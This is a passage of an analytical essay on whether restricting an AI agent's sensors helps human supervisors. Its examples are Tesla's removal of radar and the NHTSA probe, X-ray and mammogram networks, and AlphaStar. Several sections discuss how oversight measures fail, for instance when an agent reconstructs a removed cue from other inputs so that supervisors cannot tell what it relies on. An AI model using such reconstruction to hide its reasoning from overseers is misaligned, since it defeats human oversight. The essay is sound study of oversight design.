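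That month the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Bloomberg News reported that this could provide the basis for a recall. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change to cameras, and how far away the sensors can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare.

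In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the driver's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking made the software miss more real hazards. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the investigation was apparently still open in early December.

On the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision does not settle whether cameras can replace radar in fog.

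### Why crash rates do not isolate the sensors

Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's would not show what radar or lidar contributes. Waymo's cars operate without a driver in selected areas, while FSD has a human supervisor and works on a much wider range of roads. The companies also use different software. Comparing Teslas from before and after 2021 avoids some of these problems, but Tesla also kept changing its software.

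Weather can affect the comparison too. In the invented example below, the fleet with radar has half as many crashes per mile in fog but twice as many in clear weather, perhaps because its software is worse.

| Crashes per million miles | Cameras only | Cameras and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1 | 2 |
| Fog | 20 | 10 |
| Overall, if 1% of miles are in fog | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| Overall, if 10% of miles are in fog | 2.9 | 2.8 |

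The share of driving done in fog determines which fleet looks safer overall. Even separate rates for fog would not prove that radar helped, because the fleets could also differ in speed or drivers.

The crash records are incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that redactions in federal records also limit what the public can learn.

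A better test would be to fit radar to cars that still drive by camera and record what each sensor detects in fog. Researchers could then count how often the radar finds a vehicle that the cameras missed, and how often it reports one that is not there. These counts would measure both the benefit that lidar and radar supporters expect and the false alarms that worry Musk.

### Rebuilding a removed cue

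An agent may be able to infer a removed signal from its remaining inputs. Suppose engineers remove a cue with two possible values, but several other cues each indicate the right value 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among five of them recovers the missing value 84% of the time, and a vote among eleven recovers it 92% of the time, so removing one more cue would make little difference.

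This is one reason that demographic information is hard to remove from X-rays. The networks trained to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays also learned a new pattern when researchers blocked an old one. Training a model to hide a feature such as a patient's race carries a further risk, because the part that guesses race may fail during training even though a stronger classifier could still recover race from the finished features.

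Rebuilding a cue can also be useful, as when a robot without a force sensor infers resistance from the gap between its commanded and actual positions. But it undermines the argument that restricting an agent's senses lets its supervisor inspect every cue it uses. If the agent combines eleven visible cues, the supervisor can check each one and still be unable to work out what they indicate together. The supervisor can't check the cues individually either if those left after the restriction are faint pixel patterns.

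### The same view but different attention

Even when AlphaStar played with a camera view, it received a list of units and their properties, so it did not have to pick them out of a crowded screen as a person does. The final version could also select units anywhere on the map. It could target locations outside the camera view more accurately than people can, though it was less accurate than people within the view. TLO, who helped to set its limits, thought that it played fairly. His approval is good evidence of fairness, but it does not show that a spectator could have followed what the program was responding to.

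Engineers can go further and remove the detail that people do not use, for example by blurring mammograms, as Makino and colleagues did. Their results suggest that blurring might do little harm for soft tissue lesions but would be a bad choice for microcalcifications. A hospital would have to either know which kind of lesion was present before choosing how much to blur, or run two networks.

### When worse performance is a safety cost

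Lower performance becomes a safety problem when the agent's mistakes, or its refusal to act, injure people. A weaker StarCraft player harms nobody, and a robot that cannot flip a box without torque sensing may be harmless too, provided that it stops and asks for help. At the other hospital, however, masking the X-rays raised the chance of ranking a random patient with a disease below one without it from about 26% to 30%. In use, that would mean more missed disease, more false alarms or both.

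Restriction can still be worthwhile if it helps the supervisor catch enough mistakes. Suppose an unrestricted agent makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of cases and its supervisor catches a tenth of them, leaving uncaught mistakes in 1.8% of cases. If restriction raises the agent's mistake rate to 2.2%, the supervisor has to catch 18% of the mistakes to keep the uncaught rate at 1.8%. If it raises the mistake rate to 5%, the supervisor has to catch 64%. The supervisor must also avoid overruling more correct decisions than before.

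None of the tests in hospitals, games or cars measured whether people caught more mistakes when the agent sensed less. The experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they would catch many more. Wrong advice from a model made people considerably less accurate even though they could see the whole photograph of a mole.

Restriction works especially badly in poor visibility, because fog and glare affect the driver's eyes as well as the cameras. The car is then more likely to make a mistake when its supervisor is less able to catch one. A carmaker could instead keep the radar but use it only to warn the driver or slow the car. This would give the driver information they cannot get by looking at the road, but false alarms would have to be rare enough that drivers keep responding.
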